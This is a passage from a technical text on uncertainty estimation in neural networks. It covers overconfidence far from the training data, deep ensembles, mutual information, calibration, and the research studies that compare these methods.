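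Hein and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, each trained on a different image dataset. They generated random noise images and multiplied each one by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. All four networks reached that level, at median factors of 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers.

### Images have bounded pixel values

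Most of the scaled inputs in that test were not valid pictures. Pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, and multiplying by 8 pushes most of them past the maximum. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images because pixel values are bounded. A photograph of an airplane has pixel values in the same range as a photograph of a cat, so the theorem can't explain why the airplane gets a confidence of 0.97.

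Confidence can still be high when the values stay within the valid range. After the scaled noise was clipped to values between 0 and 1, each of the four networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the pictures. These pictures are odd, however, because at a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum and leaves a nearly white image with scattered darker spots.

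A second test started with valid noise pictures and changed each pixel value by at most 0.3 to raise the network's confidence. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence rose from 0.825 on the original noise to 1.000 on the altered pictures. These still looked nothing like the training photographs, but the network gave nearly all of them higher confidence than it gave real test pictures, so the AUROC fell to 0.035, far below chance. A network can therefore give meaningless input a confidence near 1 even when every pixel value is within the normal range.

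The theorem applies more directly to data without these limits, such as tables of measurements. If someone enters a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms, that value is 1,000 times too large while the rest of the record looks normal.

### What the theorem means for averaged networks

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, studied inputs of this kind, in which one value grows without limit while the others stay fixed. They also asked whether other uncertainty scores, including those that combine several networks, avoid the problem.

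Their main theorem covers four scores: softmax confidence, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree. As one input value grows, each score settles at a fixed level. The theorem requires every network in the ensemble to be a ReLU network. In the region that the growing input ends up in, each network's matrix of slopes must also contain no zeros, meaning that every input value affects every logit.

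Ulmer and Cinà expect this to hold in most cases. For one small network, they found a zero in the matrix at only about 6.3% of the points they plotted.

The theorem does not prove that the fixed level is a confident one. They prove that confidence tends to 1 only for a single network, and that proof needs the further assumption that no two classes respond equally to the growing value. An example with five networks and two classes illustrates the difference. Suppose each network is almost certain of its own answer far from the training data:

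| Far-away predictions | Averaged probability of "cat" | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five for cat | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three for cat, two for dog | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.673 |

Both rows satisfy the theorem because the scores stay the same no matter how much further the input moves. In the top row, the ensemble gives no warning. In the bottom row, its warning score is close to the two-class maximum of 0.693, even though each network alone would assign full confidence to one class.

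Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs when the theorem's conditions hold. That is reasonable as a warning, since the networks aren't guaranteed to disagree, and an extreme input may score no higher than a slightly unusual one. But a constant score can still be high, so the theorem doesn't rule out detection by an ensemble. They don't establish how the score's final level depends on the differences between the networks.

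Their plots support this more limited reading. They trained several models on points in two interlocking crescents and mapped the uncertainty across the plane. A single network had large areas of constant, high confidence far from any data. Using mutual information in an ordinary ensemble to measure uncertainty reduced the problem, and an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ, almost removed it. These data had only two dimensions, though, while images have thousands.

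### Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar pictures

Pearce and colleagues argue that two-dimensional examples are misleading about how deep networks handle pictures. In two dimensions, the easiest way to make an unfamiliar input is to move far from the data, and the network has hardly any features to extract. An unfamiliar picture, by contrast, usually has ordinary pixel values but different content. They identify two effects, not deliberately designed into the network, that lower softmax confidence on such pictures.

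Both effects involve the last layer. By that point, the network has turned the picture into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Each class has a weight vector of the same size, and the class's logit is

logit = (length of weight vector) × (length of feature vector) × cos(angle between them)

plus an offset, which is small in trained networks. A long feature vector that points in the direction of one class therefore gives high confidence. Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and rabbit, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart:

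| Feature vector | Logits for cat, dog and rabbit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length 6, pointing toward cat | 6, −3, −3 | 0.9998 |
| Length 2, pointing toward cat | 2, −1, −1 | 0.909 |
| Length 6, halfway between cat and dog | 3, 3, −6 | 0.50 |

Confidence falls if the feature vector gets shorter or if it points between classes. Shortening it has the same effect as raising the temperature.

One of the two effects is the placement of the decision boundaries. Pearce and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions such as equally common classes, that spreading the class directions evenly minimizes the training loss. Even spacing also leaves more room between the classes, where an unfamiliar input gets lower confidence than most training examples. In trained networks with 2 to 1,000 classes, they found roughly even spacing, except that related classes, such as dog breeds, were somewhat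 closer together.

To test whether the placement matters, they returned to their test with three classes of digits and pictures of clothing. In some networks they fixed the last layer's weights in advance and trained only the rest:

| Last-layer weights | Accuracy on digits | AUROC against clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Learned normally | 99.5% | 0.986 |
| Fixed, evenly spread | 99.6% | 0.989 |
| Fixed, three uneven arrangements | 99.2% to 99.5% | 0.695 to 0.736 |

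All the networks classified digits about equally well, so accuracy would not have revealed the large difference in detection. The experiment is good evidence that placement affects detection, at least in a small network with three easy classes.

The other effect is filtering, in which training encourages a deep network to keep the features that separate its classes and discard the rest. An unfamiliar picture usually lacks those features or has them in an unusual combination, so its feature vector tends to be shorter or to point between classes. Pearce and colleagues observed both changes in their networks and found that greater depth strengthened the filtering.

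They also tested filtering on a much wider range of inputs than an ordinary dataset contains. They shrank the handwritten digits to 9 by 9 pixels, each either black or white, which allows 2^81 possible pictures. They trained a network on these digits, fed it 2^27 random pictures (about 134 million) and looked at the five pictures it classified most confidently in each class. These five were noisy, but all had features that resembled the digits.

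The noise search by Hein and colleagues had the opposite result. It found pictures that resembled no training example but were classified with complete confidence. The difference probably lies in how the two groups looked for such pictures, although they also used different networks and image formats. Even 134 million random samples cover only about one in 18 quadrillion of the possible 9-by-9 pictures, and would almost never include the rare cases that a directed search can find. Filtering is therefore a reason to expect lower confidence on an arbitrary unfamiliar picture, but it offers little protection against someone trying to fool the network. Pearce and colleagues limit their claims to inputs that nobody designed for that purpose.

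The formula for the logits also explains why the theorem and these experiments don't contradict each other. Multiplying an input by a large number lengthens its feature vector, which raises the confidence, while replacing a cat with unrelated content usually shortens the vector, which lowers the confidence.

### When the two effects fail

Pearce and colleagues describe several ways in which an unfamiliar picture can still get high confidence or fail to stand out:

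- Saturation: the computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1 for both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, so it can't rank them. A temperature of 10 largely fixes this.
- Extrapolation: the feature vector lands outside the range of the training examples but in an area of high confidence. This is the closest equivalent to the theorem's far-away inputs.
- Ambiguous training data: some familiar pictures deserve low confidence too, like the ambiguous digits, so an unfamiliar one stands out less.
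- Feature overlap: the network gives an unfamiliar picture nearly the same feature vector as a familiar one. In one case, a network trained on clothing confused digits with ankle boots.

They estimated how much each problem reduces detection. They trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. They compared softmax entropy with a density score, which measures how unusual a feature vector is compared with those of the training examples. If the density score detected a picture that entropy missed, the feature vector still contained the necessary information and softmax had failed to use it. They attributed the remaining errors to feature overlap:

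| Training data | AUROC with entropy | AUROC with density | Loss from extrapolation or ambiguity | Loss from feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Clothing | 0.887 | 0.985 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| House numbers | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Average | 0.884 | 0.926 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

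Saturation caused no measurable loss in these tests. Overlap caused more loss than extrapolation on average, but how much each contributed depended heavily on the dataset. For clothing, a better score would have recovered most of the loss. For CIFAR-100, even the density score ranked a large share of the pictures wrongly, and a better way of using the same feature vectors might not have helped much.

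The estimate for overlap is probably somewhat too high, because any error in how the density score describes the training features also counts as overlap. Pearce and colleagues worked hard to tune the score, but they could not measure the overlap directly.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet did much better. After further training on pictures of pets, flowers, bean leaves, satellite views or cancer tissue, they reached an average AUROC of 0.995 with entropy and almost 1 with density. Pretraining may have given them a wider range of features, including some the new task didn't need. But this comparison also used different datasets, and flowers are easy to tell from satellite views, so pretraining may not work as well for pictures that closely resemble the known classes.

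### Preventing certainty far from the data

Neither a threshold nor a temperature fixes the problem of high confidence far from the training data, so any solution has to change the training or the network itself. Hein and colleagues tried changing the training. Like outlier exposure, their method trains the network to give every class the same probability, but on noise instead of real pictures. In a stronger version, they also searched near each noise picture for the input that gave the highest confidence and trained on that.

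For the CIFAR-10 network, the stronger version reduced average confidence on the deliberately altered noise from 1.000 to 0.112, without increasing the error rate on familiar pictures. It also raised the AUROC against photographs of house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981. Against CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much more like the training data, the AUROC hardly changed (0.856 to 0.852).

The theorem still applied after training on noise, which lowers confidence near that noise but leaves the network affine in each of its outer regions. The median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

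A radial basis function (RBF) network avoids the problem because it computes its logits differently. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γr²), where r is the distance from the input to a training example and γ sets how quickly the term shrinks. Far from every example, all the terms approach zero, so the logits become equal and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

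r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With two classes, A = 10, γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.5 is enough to keep both probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51. However, this kind of network compares raw pixel values, and two photographs of the same cat can differ greatly in those. Hein and colleagues called it an important open problem to get a similar guarantee for the kinds of neural network in common use.

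In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with weights that must be positive. Ordinary logits use the unsquared features, so the extra logit eventually grows faster than all the others.

They prove that for any kind of network with this extra class, the probability of an original class can't tend to 1 as the input grows. For ReLU networks, they prove a stronger result under a condition similar to the one in the 2018 theorem. For almost any input, the probability of the extra class tends to 1 as the input grows.

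The proof guarantees that the extra class eventually overtakes the others, but this can happen far from the training data. Suppose the network has one feature, equal to the distance d, and the logits are d for cat, −d for dog and 0.1d² − 5 for the extra class. At a distance of 5, these are 5, −5 and −2.5, and the network gives cat a probability of 0.9994. The extra class only overtakes cat at a distance of about 13.7. At 20, its logit is 35 against 20 for cat, whose probability is then practically zero.

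To make the extra class useful nearby as well, Rashid and colleagues trained it on 300,000 miscellaneous pictures. They tested detection with noise multiplied by 10,000 and with six more realistic sets, two of which were also noise. The table gives FPR@95 for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Far-away inputs accepted | More realistic inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 51.1% |
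| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
| Density score | 0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6.0% |

The ordinary extra class did about as well on the realistic inputs as the one with squared features. This suggests that the improvement there came from adding an extra class and training it on miscellaneous pictures, while squaring the features solved the far-away problem. The 20% for the ordinary extra class is an average over five runs with a standard error of 20 points, which is what one complete failure and four perfect runs would produce. Outlier exposure also used miscellaneous pictures in training, but the resulting model accepted every far-away input. A team that tests only on realistic pictures could easily miss this weakness.

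Some networks don't meet the conditions of the original theorem. Layer normalization, a standard component of transformers, rescales the activations for each input separately. Rashid and colleagues point out that later layers therefore receive values of limited size, so the logits are bounded and the confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalization doesn't bound the logits, because it rescales using averages from the training data, and a far-away input can still produce huge values.

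However, limiting the logits doesn't guarantee low confidence. If the logits of two classes can differ by at most 10, the confidence can still reach 0.99995. Many recent networks also replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that behaves almost the same for large positive and negative values. GELU networks without layer normalization therefore plausibly behave like ReLU networks far from the training data, but Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their proofs extend to GELU.

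## Building a deep ensemble and measuring its disagreement

A deep ensemble averages the output probabilities of several separately trained networks, called members, and the disagreement among members gives a second warning score. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights instead of one value for each. Contestants in machine learning competitions already used ensembles to improve accuracy, and the new question was whether ensembles also measure uncertainty well.

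### The recipe

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a network gets the best expected score by outputting the true probabilities.
2. Optionally, add adversarial training, which also trains each network on slightly altered copies of the examples.
3. Train about five networks on the whole training set, each with its own random starting weights and its own random order of examples.
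4. For each new input, average the members' probabilities with equal weights.

The first step usually requires no change, because the standard loss, −log(probability given to the correct label), is a proper scoring rule. So is the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between each class's probability and the correct answer (1 for the right class, 0 for the others). Lower scores are better. Suppose 70% of blurry pictures of a certain kind show a cat and the rest show a dog. A network that outputs 0.7 for cat on these pictures has an expected Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.50 if it outputs 0.5 and 0.60 if it outputs 1.

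For the second step, let x be a training example and ε a small number. The altered copy is

x' = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

Adversarial training shifts every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the network on the original and shifted versions with the same label. This is meant to make the predicted probabilities change smoothly around each example. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set ε to 1% of the input range, or 2.55 for pixel values from 0 to 255. On handwritten digits, adversarial training improved the results for every ensemble size. On house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as they added networks, so they don't consider it strictly necessary.

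The last step averages probabilities rather than logits, and this choice can change the result considerably. If three members give cat a probability of 0.98 and two give it 0.02, the average probability is 0.596. Averaging the logits and then applying softmax would give 0.685.

### Why every member trains on all the data

Bagging is an older way to make ensemble members differ. It trains each member on a bootstrap sample, made by drawing N times at random from the N training examples and putting each example back after drawing it. A given example has a (1 − 1/N)^N chance of never being drawn, which is about 0.37 for large N, so each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. For CIFAR-10, that is about 31,600 of the 50,000 training pictures.

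Bagging makes sense for models that would otherwise be the same. Neural networks already differ, because training from different random starts leads to different solutions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random starts and shuffled examples gave enough variety, and that bagging made their results worse. An ensemble benefits when its members are individually accurate and make different mistakes, and bagging makes their mistakes more varied at the expense of some individual accuracy.

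### What five networks cost

A five-member ensemble needs five times as much storage as a single network, and five times as much computation for training and for each prediction. If one network takes ten hours to train on one machine, the ensemble takes 50 machine-hours. The members train independently, so five machines can finish in ten hours.

Several methods reduce the computation an ensemble needs by making members share weights or a training run. Snapshot ensembles save copies of one network at different points during training, and BatchEnsemble gives each member a slightly modified version of the same weights. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that sharing limits how much the members can differ. Snapshots typically stay near one solution, and a 2026 study they cite found that BatchEnsemble members had nearly identical outputs. The members of such an ensemble can agree mainly because they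 are almost the same network.

If memory is limited, a team can also train one small network to imitate the ensemble, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest. But if that network learns only the averaged probabilities, it loses the information about how much the ensemble's members disagreed.

### Splitting predictive entropy into two parts

Predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged probabilities, can be high because each member is unsure or because the members are sure of different answers. A short derivation shows how to separate these two causes.

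Let p_mi be the probability that member m gives class i, and let q_i be the average of these probabilities over the M members. Predictive entropy is

H(q) = −Σ_i q_i log q_i

Replacing the first q_i with the average it stands for gives

H(q) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_i p_mi log q_i

The members' average entropy has the same form, with p_mi inside the logarithm:

average entropy = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_i p_mi log p_mi

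Subtracting the second from the first leaves the mutual information:

mutual information = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_i p_mi log(p_mi / q_i)

For each member, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that member's probabilities and the average. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical. Predictive entropy therefore equals average member entropy plus mutual information, and mutual information is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement by summing these divergences without dividing by M, so their score is M times the mutual information.

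Three cases, each with two classes and five ensemble members, show how the parts behave. The logarithms are base 2, so values are in bits and the maximum entropy is 1.

| Members' probabilities of "cat" | Average | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Five at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three at 0.98, two at 0.02 | 0.596 | 0.973 | 0.141 | 0.832 |

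The second and third rows have almost the same predictive entropy, so an entropy threshold would treat them alike. Mutual information distinguishes them. In the second row, every member splits its probability between 1 and 7, which is appropriate for a digit that is equally likely to be either. In the third, each member puts nearly all its probability on one label, but the label differs between members.

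Neither score gives a warning in the first row, but the answer may still be wrong. If the picture shows an airplane and all five networks rely on the same cat-like feature, all five confidently predict "cat".

### What averaging improves

The Brier score shows exactly how much a team gains by averaging. Let y_i be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A member's error on class i splits into its distance from the ensemble average and the average's own error:

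p_mi − y_i = (p_mi − q_i) + (q_i − y_i)

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term. The cross terms cancel when added over all members, because the members' distances from their own average add up to zero. What remains is

members' average Brier score − ensemble's Brier score = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_i (p_mi − q_i)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. In the third case above, suppose the picture shows a cat. The three members that gave "cat" a probability of 0.98 each have a Brier score of 0.0008, and the two that gave it 0.02 each have 1.9208, so the average is 0.7688. The ensemble's score is 2 × 0.404², or 0.3264, which is 0.4424 lower. The variance is 0.2212 for each class, which also adds up to 0.4424 over the two classes.

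The variance doesn't depend on the correct label, so the gain would also be 0.442 if the correct label were dog. But that gain is relative to a member picked at random. For the cat, three of the five members would have scored much better alone than the ensemble did.

When all members make the same error, their predictions have zero variance and averaging them doesn't improve the score. If all five give cat 0.98 and dog 0.02 for a picture of a dog, each member has a Brier score of 1.921, and so does the ensemble.

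The identity also explains why the first few members help most. Averaged over random seeds, the variance within an ensemble of M members is (1 − 1/M) times the variance among all the networks that the training procedure could produce. Two members therefore achieve half of the possible gain, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%. The ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues follow this pattern closely. In the table, the last column uses only the Brier scores for one and two members to predict the rest (the scores are summed over the classes, as above):

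| Members | Wrong labels | Brier score | Predicted Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.317 | |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.294 | |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.275 | 0.276 |

By the same calculation, an unlimited number of members would lower the score only to about 0.271, because averaging removes only the error due to random training choices.

### What the members' spread estimates

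Because the members share their training data, their spread reflects random training choices but not the chance involved in which examples the team collected. Jain and Bates describe how to estimate both parts:

1. Make several reweighted versions of the training set by giving every example a random positive weight. No example drops out completely, unlike in an ordinary bootstrap sample.
2. Train a whole ensemble on each version, varying only the random seeds within it.
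3. Compute the mutual information within each ensemble and average the results. This is the part due to training randomness.
4. Average the predictions within each ensemble, then compute the mutual information among those averages. This is the part due to the data sample.

The two parts add up to the mutual information among all the networks. Suppose we train two networks with different seeds on each of two versions of the data. The first pair gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and the second pair gives 0.5 and 0.3. The total mutual information is 0.16 bits, of which 0.04 comes from differences within the pairs and 0.12 from the difference between the pair averages, 0.8 and 0.4. An ensemble trained on only one version could detect only the differences between seeds.

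Jain and Bates applied this procedure to four deep learning tasks. The table expresses the other quantities as multiples of the part due to training randomness, using lines fitted across the test examples:

| Task | Part due to the data sample | Ordinary deep ensemble | Rank correlation between the ensemble and the training part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
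| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The ordinary ensemble measured training randomness well and ranked inputs in nearly the same order. Combining the first two columns suggests it captured roughly half to four-fifths of the total. The part it missed was smallest for CIFAR-10 and largest for the skin lesions, whose training set had only 900 pictures.

Measuring the missing part requires training many more networks. For CIFAR-10, Jain and Bates trained ten networks on each of ten reweighted datasets, for a total of 100 in addition to the ordinary ensemble. Few teams could train that many copies of a large network.

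They infer from these results that a team may reduce its uncertainty more by enlarging the ensemble than by collecting more data. This is plausible if uncertainty means the error of the averaged prediction on familiar inputs. But adding members does not generally lower the mutual information used as the warning score, because each new member differs from the others as much as the earlier members differ from one another.

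### Early evidence on unseen classes

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested whether ensembles become less certain about classes that were missing from the training data. They trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of letters, then trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10's everyday objects. In a third test, they trained on ImageNet's dogs and used its other categories as unseen classes. In the first two tests, they compared the ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages repeated predictions from one trained network, with random units switched off each time.

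Adding networks to the ensemble raised its predictive entropy on the letters much faster than adding repetitions did for dropout. Dropout still gave some letters nearly zero entropy, which means it was almost completely confident in a single digit. On a mix of digits and letters, the ensemble's high-confidence answers were also right more often than dropout's. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

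These results, mainly histograms and curves, established the method's reputation. They show that entropy rises on unfamiliar pictures, but not how many of those pictures a particular threshold would accept.

### Evidence under increasing corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a larger comparison, mostly under covariate shift. (Lakshminarayanan was also an author of this study.) They distorted the test pictures of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity each. The correct labels stayed the same, so they could measure accuracy and calibration at every level. Their ensembles had ten members. The table gives the median over all the distorted test sets, and lower is better:

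| Method | CIFAR-10, Brier score | CIFAR-10, ECE | ImageNet, Brier score | ImageNet, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

The ensemble had the best Brier scores on both datasets. Its calibration advantage was clearest under strong distortion. On CIFAR-10, its median ECE was slightly worse than dropout's, but at the 75th percentile, where the distortions did more damage, its ECE was 0.110, compared with 0.174 for dropout and 0.180 for temperature scaling. A temperature fitted to clean pictures became less suitable as the distortion increased.

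The ensemble's advantage is unlikely to come simply from ten networks having more weights than one. Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters in each layer, and these were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong distortion. However, doubling the filters gives only about four times as many weights, not the ten times that an ensemble of ten has.

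The ensemble did not do best in every test. In a test on predicting ad clicks, its median ECE was 0.100, about the same as the single network's 0.097, although the ensemble's Brier score was better. Dropout did better than the ensemble once the researchers randomized more than 60% of the categorical input values. On MNIST, a Bayesian method performed best on rotated and shifted digits, and most methods gave confident but wrong predictions for pictures of letters.

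In the hardest test, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and mixed sequences from 60 other classes into the test data. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their answers with at least 0.9 confidence were correct.

### A comparison from 2026

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for measuring uncertainty in deep learning. They add that the ensembles' advantage narrows when the individual networks are properly calibrated, and that common measures on familiar data exaggerate it unless the comparison controls for calibration. A fair test should therefore give every method the same opportunity for calibration.

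Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, ran such a test at NVIDIA. Their networks predict the pressure and friction of air on a car's surface, replacing slow simulations. Because these outputs are numbers rather than classes, they measured disagreement as the standard deviation across members. They trained the networks only on fastbacks, which have a long sloping rear, and also tested them on notchbacks and estate cars. They compared a five-member ensemble to dropout and to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its uncertainty on distance from training examples.

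Each method produced intervals that should contain the simulated value 95% of the time. The researchers then rescaled the intervals using 100 separate fastbacks and applied the same correction to all three body styles:

| Method | Fastbacks, before rescaling | Fastbacks, after | Notchbacks, after | Estate cars, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 68.1% | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 51.1% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
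| Gaussian process | 90.0% | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |

The ensemble's original spread was far too small to use as a margin of error, so the correction multiplied it by about 3. After that, its intervals were most reliable on the unfamiliar body styles. But the spread still grew too little with the change in body style, rising only 11% from fastbacks to estate cars while the pressure error rose 35%. As a detector, the ensemble separated estate cars from fastbacks fairly well (AUROC 0.883), but it was close to chance on notchbacks (0.562).

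These figures come from one ensemble on one regression problem, so they don't carry over to a cat-dog classifier. Dropout required one training run and 20 evaluations per car, while the ensemble required five training runs and five evaluations per car. An ensemble can therefore take less compute to run than dropout, even though it takes more to train.

### How many members to train

An ensemble of five members is a reasonable default for improving predictions. Ovadia and colleagues tried up to 50 members on CIFAR-10 and found that five gave most of the benefit, which is consistent with the 1 − 1/M formula.

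Measuring disagreement reliably takes more members. Tangsali and colleagues point out that, under idealized assumptions, a standard deviation estimated from five members has a relative standard error of about 35%. The same formula gives 24% for ten members. Small ensembles can also easily miss rare answers. If one in ten networks trained this way would label an input "dog", there is a 59% chance that none of five members will, and a 35% chance that none of ten will.

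Changing the number of members also changes the scale of the score. Mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of members, so the score of a five-member ensemble is at most 2.32 bits, even with 1,000 classes. A threshold chosen for five members needs to be chosen again for ten.

### Which score to threshold

The natural score for rejecting likely mistakes is the confidence of the averaged probabilities. A team can compare its costs and error rates on held-out data as it would for a single network. In the three cases above, a threshold of 0.9 rejects the inputs with averages of 0.5 and 0.596 and accepts the one with 0.98.

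Mutual information alone is a poor choice for this purpose. It is zero when all five members output 0.5, so a threshold on mutual information would accept an answer with a 50% chance of being wrong. It is better suited to finding inputs on which training left the answer undetermined. A system can use both scores and reject an input if either crosses its threshold.

The variance of the members' probabilities is a third option, and it can rank inputs differently. Jain and Bates show that a given variance adds more mutual information when the true probability is near 0 or 1. Two members at 0.46 and 0.54 have the same variance as two at 0.01 and 0.09, but the first pair's mutual information is 0.005 bits and the second pair's is 0.028. The higher value near 0 or 1 makes sense if the aim is to find uncertainty that more data could remove, because the outcome there is almost certain and any doubt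 comes mostly from the model.

### Recalibrating after averaging

Averaging pulls probabilities toward the middle whenever the members disagree. This can improve calibration if the members were overconfident, but it makes the ensemble underconfident if they were well calibrated.

Suppose two networks sort inputs into two classes. Each always has a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90% of inputs, so both are perfectly calibrated, and they never make a mistake on the same input. On 80% of inputs both are right, with an averaged confidence of 0.9. On the other 20% they disagree, so the average is 0.5 and a random choice between the two labels is right half the time. Overall, the ensemble is right on 90% of inputs, but its average confidence is only 0.82.

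The team should therefore average first and then fit a temperature to the result on held-out data. The averaged probabilities don't come with logits, but their logarithms can be used instead. In the example, the best temperature would be below 1, because the confidence needs to rise. Gillis and Trappenberg also warn that carelessly combining ensembles with data augmentation, which trains networks on altered copies of the examples, can worsen calibration, which is another reason to check the finished ensemble as well as its members.

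Recalibrating the average leaves the mutual information unchanged as long as the team computes it from the members' original outputs, but applying a temperature to each member changes it. With T = 2, members at 0.98 and 0.02 move to 0.875 and 0.125, and the mutual information in the third case falls from 0.832 to 0.440 bits. The members still disagree about the label, but a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag the input.

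### Why cross-validation folds are not a deep ensemble

Many teams already have five trained networks from cross-validation, a way to estimate accuracy without a separate test set. They divide the data into five parts, called folds, and train each network with a different fold left out. Averaging these networks requires no further training, so teams may treat their disagreement as if it came from a deep ensemble.

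Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, found that studies of medical image segmentation, where a network labels every point of a scan, commonly describe networks trained on cross-validation folds as deep ensembles. They checked 14 studies that used ensembles to measure uncertainty, and seven did this.

Each fold network trains on only 80% of the data. If a rare kind of tumor appears mostly in one fold, the network that never trained on that fold may disagree with the other four. The disagreement then reflects examples that the team has but withheld from one network. Folds add some of the data variation that an ordinary ensemble misses, but they mix it with the effects of random seeds and smaller training sets. Jain and Bates's procedure separates the effects of data variation from those of random seeds and gives every network all the examples.

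Kirscher and colleagues compared five fold networks with five networks trained on all the training data, using the same architecture and settings. They used three datasets in which several experts had marked each image. The table gives the calibration error and a measure of how badly disagreement ranks the failed cases, both multiplied by 100, where lower is better:

| Dataset | Calibration error, folds | Calibration error, deep ensemble | Ranking error, folds | Ranking error, deep ensemble |
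|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic MRI | 19.3 | 16.7 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| Abdominal CT | 19.6 | 18.3 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Photographs of the retina | 19.9 | 17.9 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

Segmentation accuracy was nearly the same for both. The improvement in calibration was statistically significant on all three datasets. The deep ensemble ranked failures better in every comparison, but the differences were small, and the researchers don't mark any of them as significant. Under distribution shift, neither method was consistently better.

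The folds' one advantage was that, on the CT scans and retina photographs, their predictive entropy was slightly better than the deep ensembles' at matching the places where the experts disagreed. Kirscher and colleagues therefore recommend folds for modelling ambiguity and deep ensembles for deciding which cases to send to a person.

Folds also complicate recalibration. Four of the five networks have trained on any given example in the folds, so the ensemble's averaged confidence on it will usually be too high. To fit a temperature or choose a threshold for the averaged output, a team must set aside further labelled examples that none of the networks trained on.

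## When ensemble members agree on a wrong answer

An ensemble can flag an unfamiliar input only if its members disagree about it. The usual reason to expect disagreement is that the members share only their training data. The loss pushes them toward the same answers near the training examples but no longer constrains them far away, where different random starts should lead to different answers. Ulmer and Cinà's maps of two interlocking crescents roughly showed this pattern, but those data had only two dimensions. Tests on images, road networks and medical records have had mixed results.

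### How separately trained networks come to agree

Suppose most cat photographs in a training set show a plain wall behind the animal, and most dog photographs show grass. The background alone separates the two classes fairly well, so a network can lower its training loss by using it, whatever its starting weights. Such a feature is called a shortcut. An airplane against a plain grey sky has the background of a typical cat photograph. If all five members of an ensemble have learned the shortcut, they can all confidently predict "cat", and their mutual information is close to zero.

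The members usually also share an architecture and training procedure, which makes the same features easy for all of them to learn. Random initialization gives them different weights, but it doesn't push any of them toward using the animal's shape instead of the color behind it.

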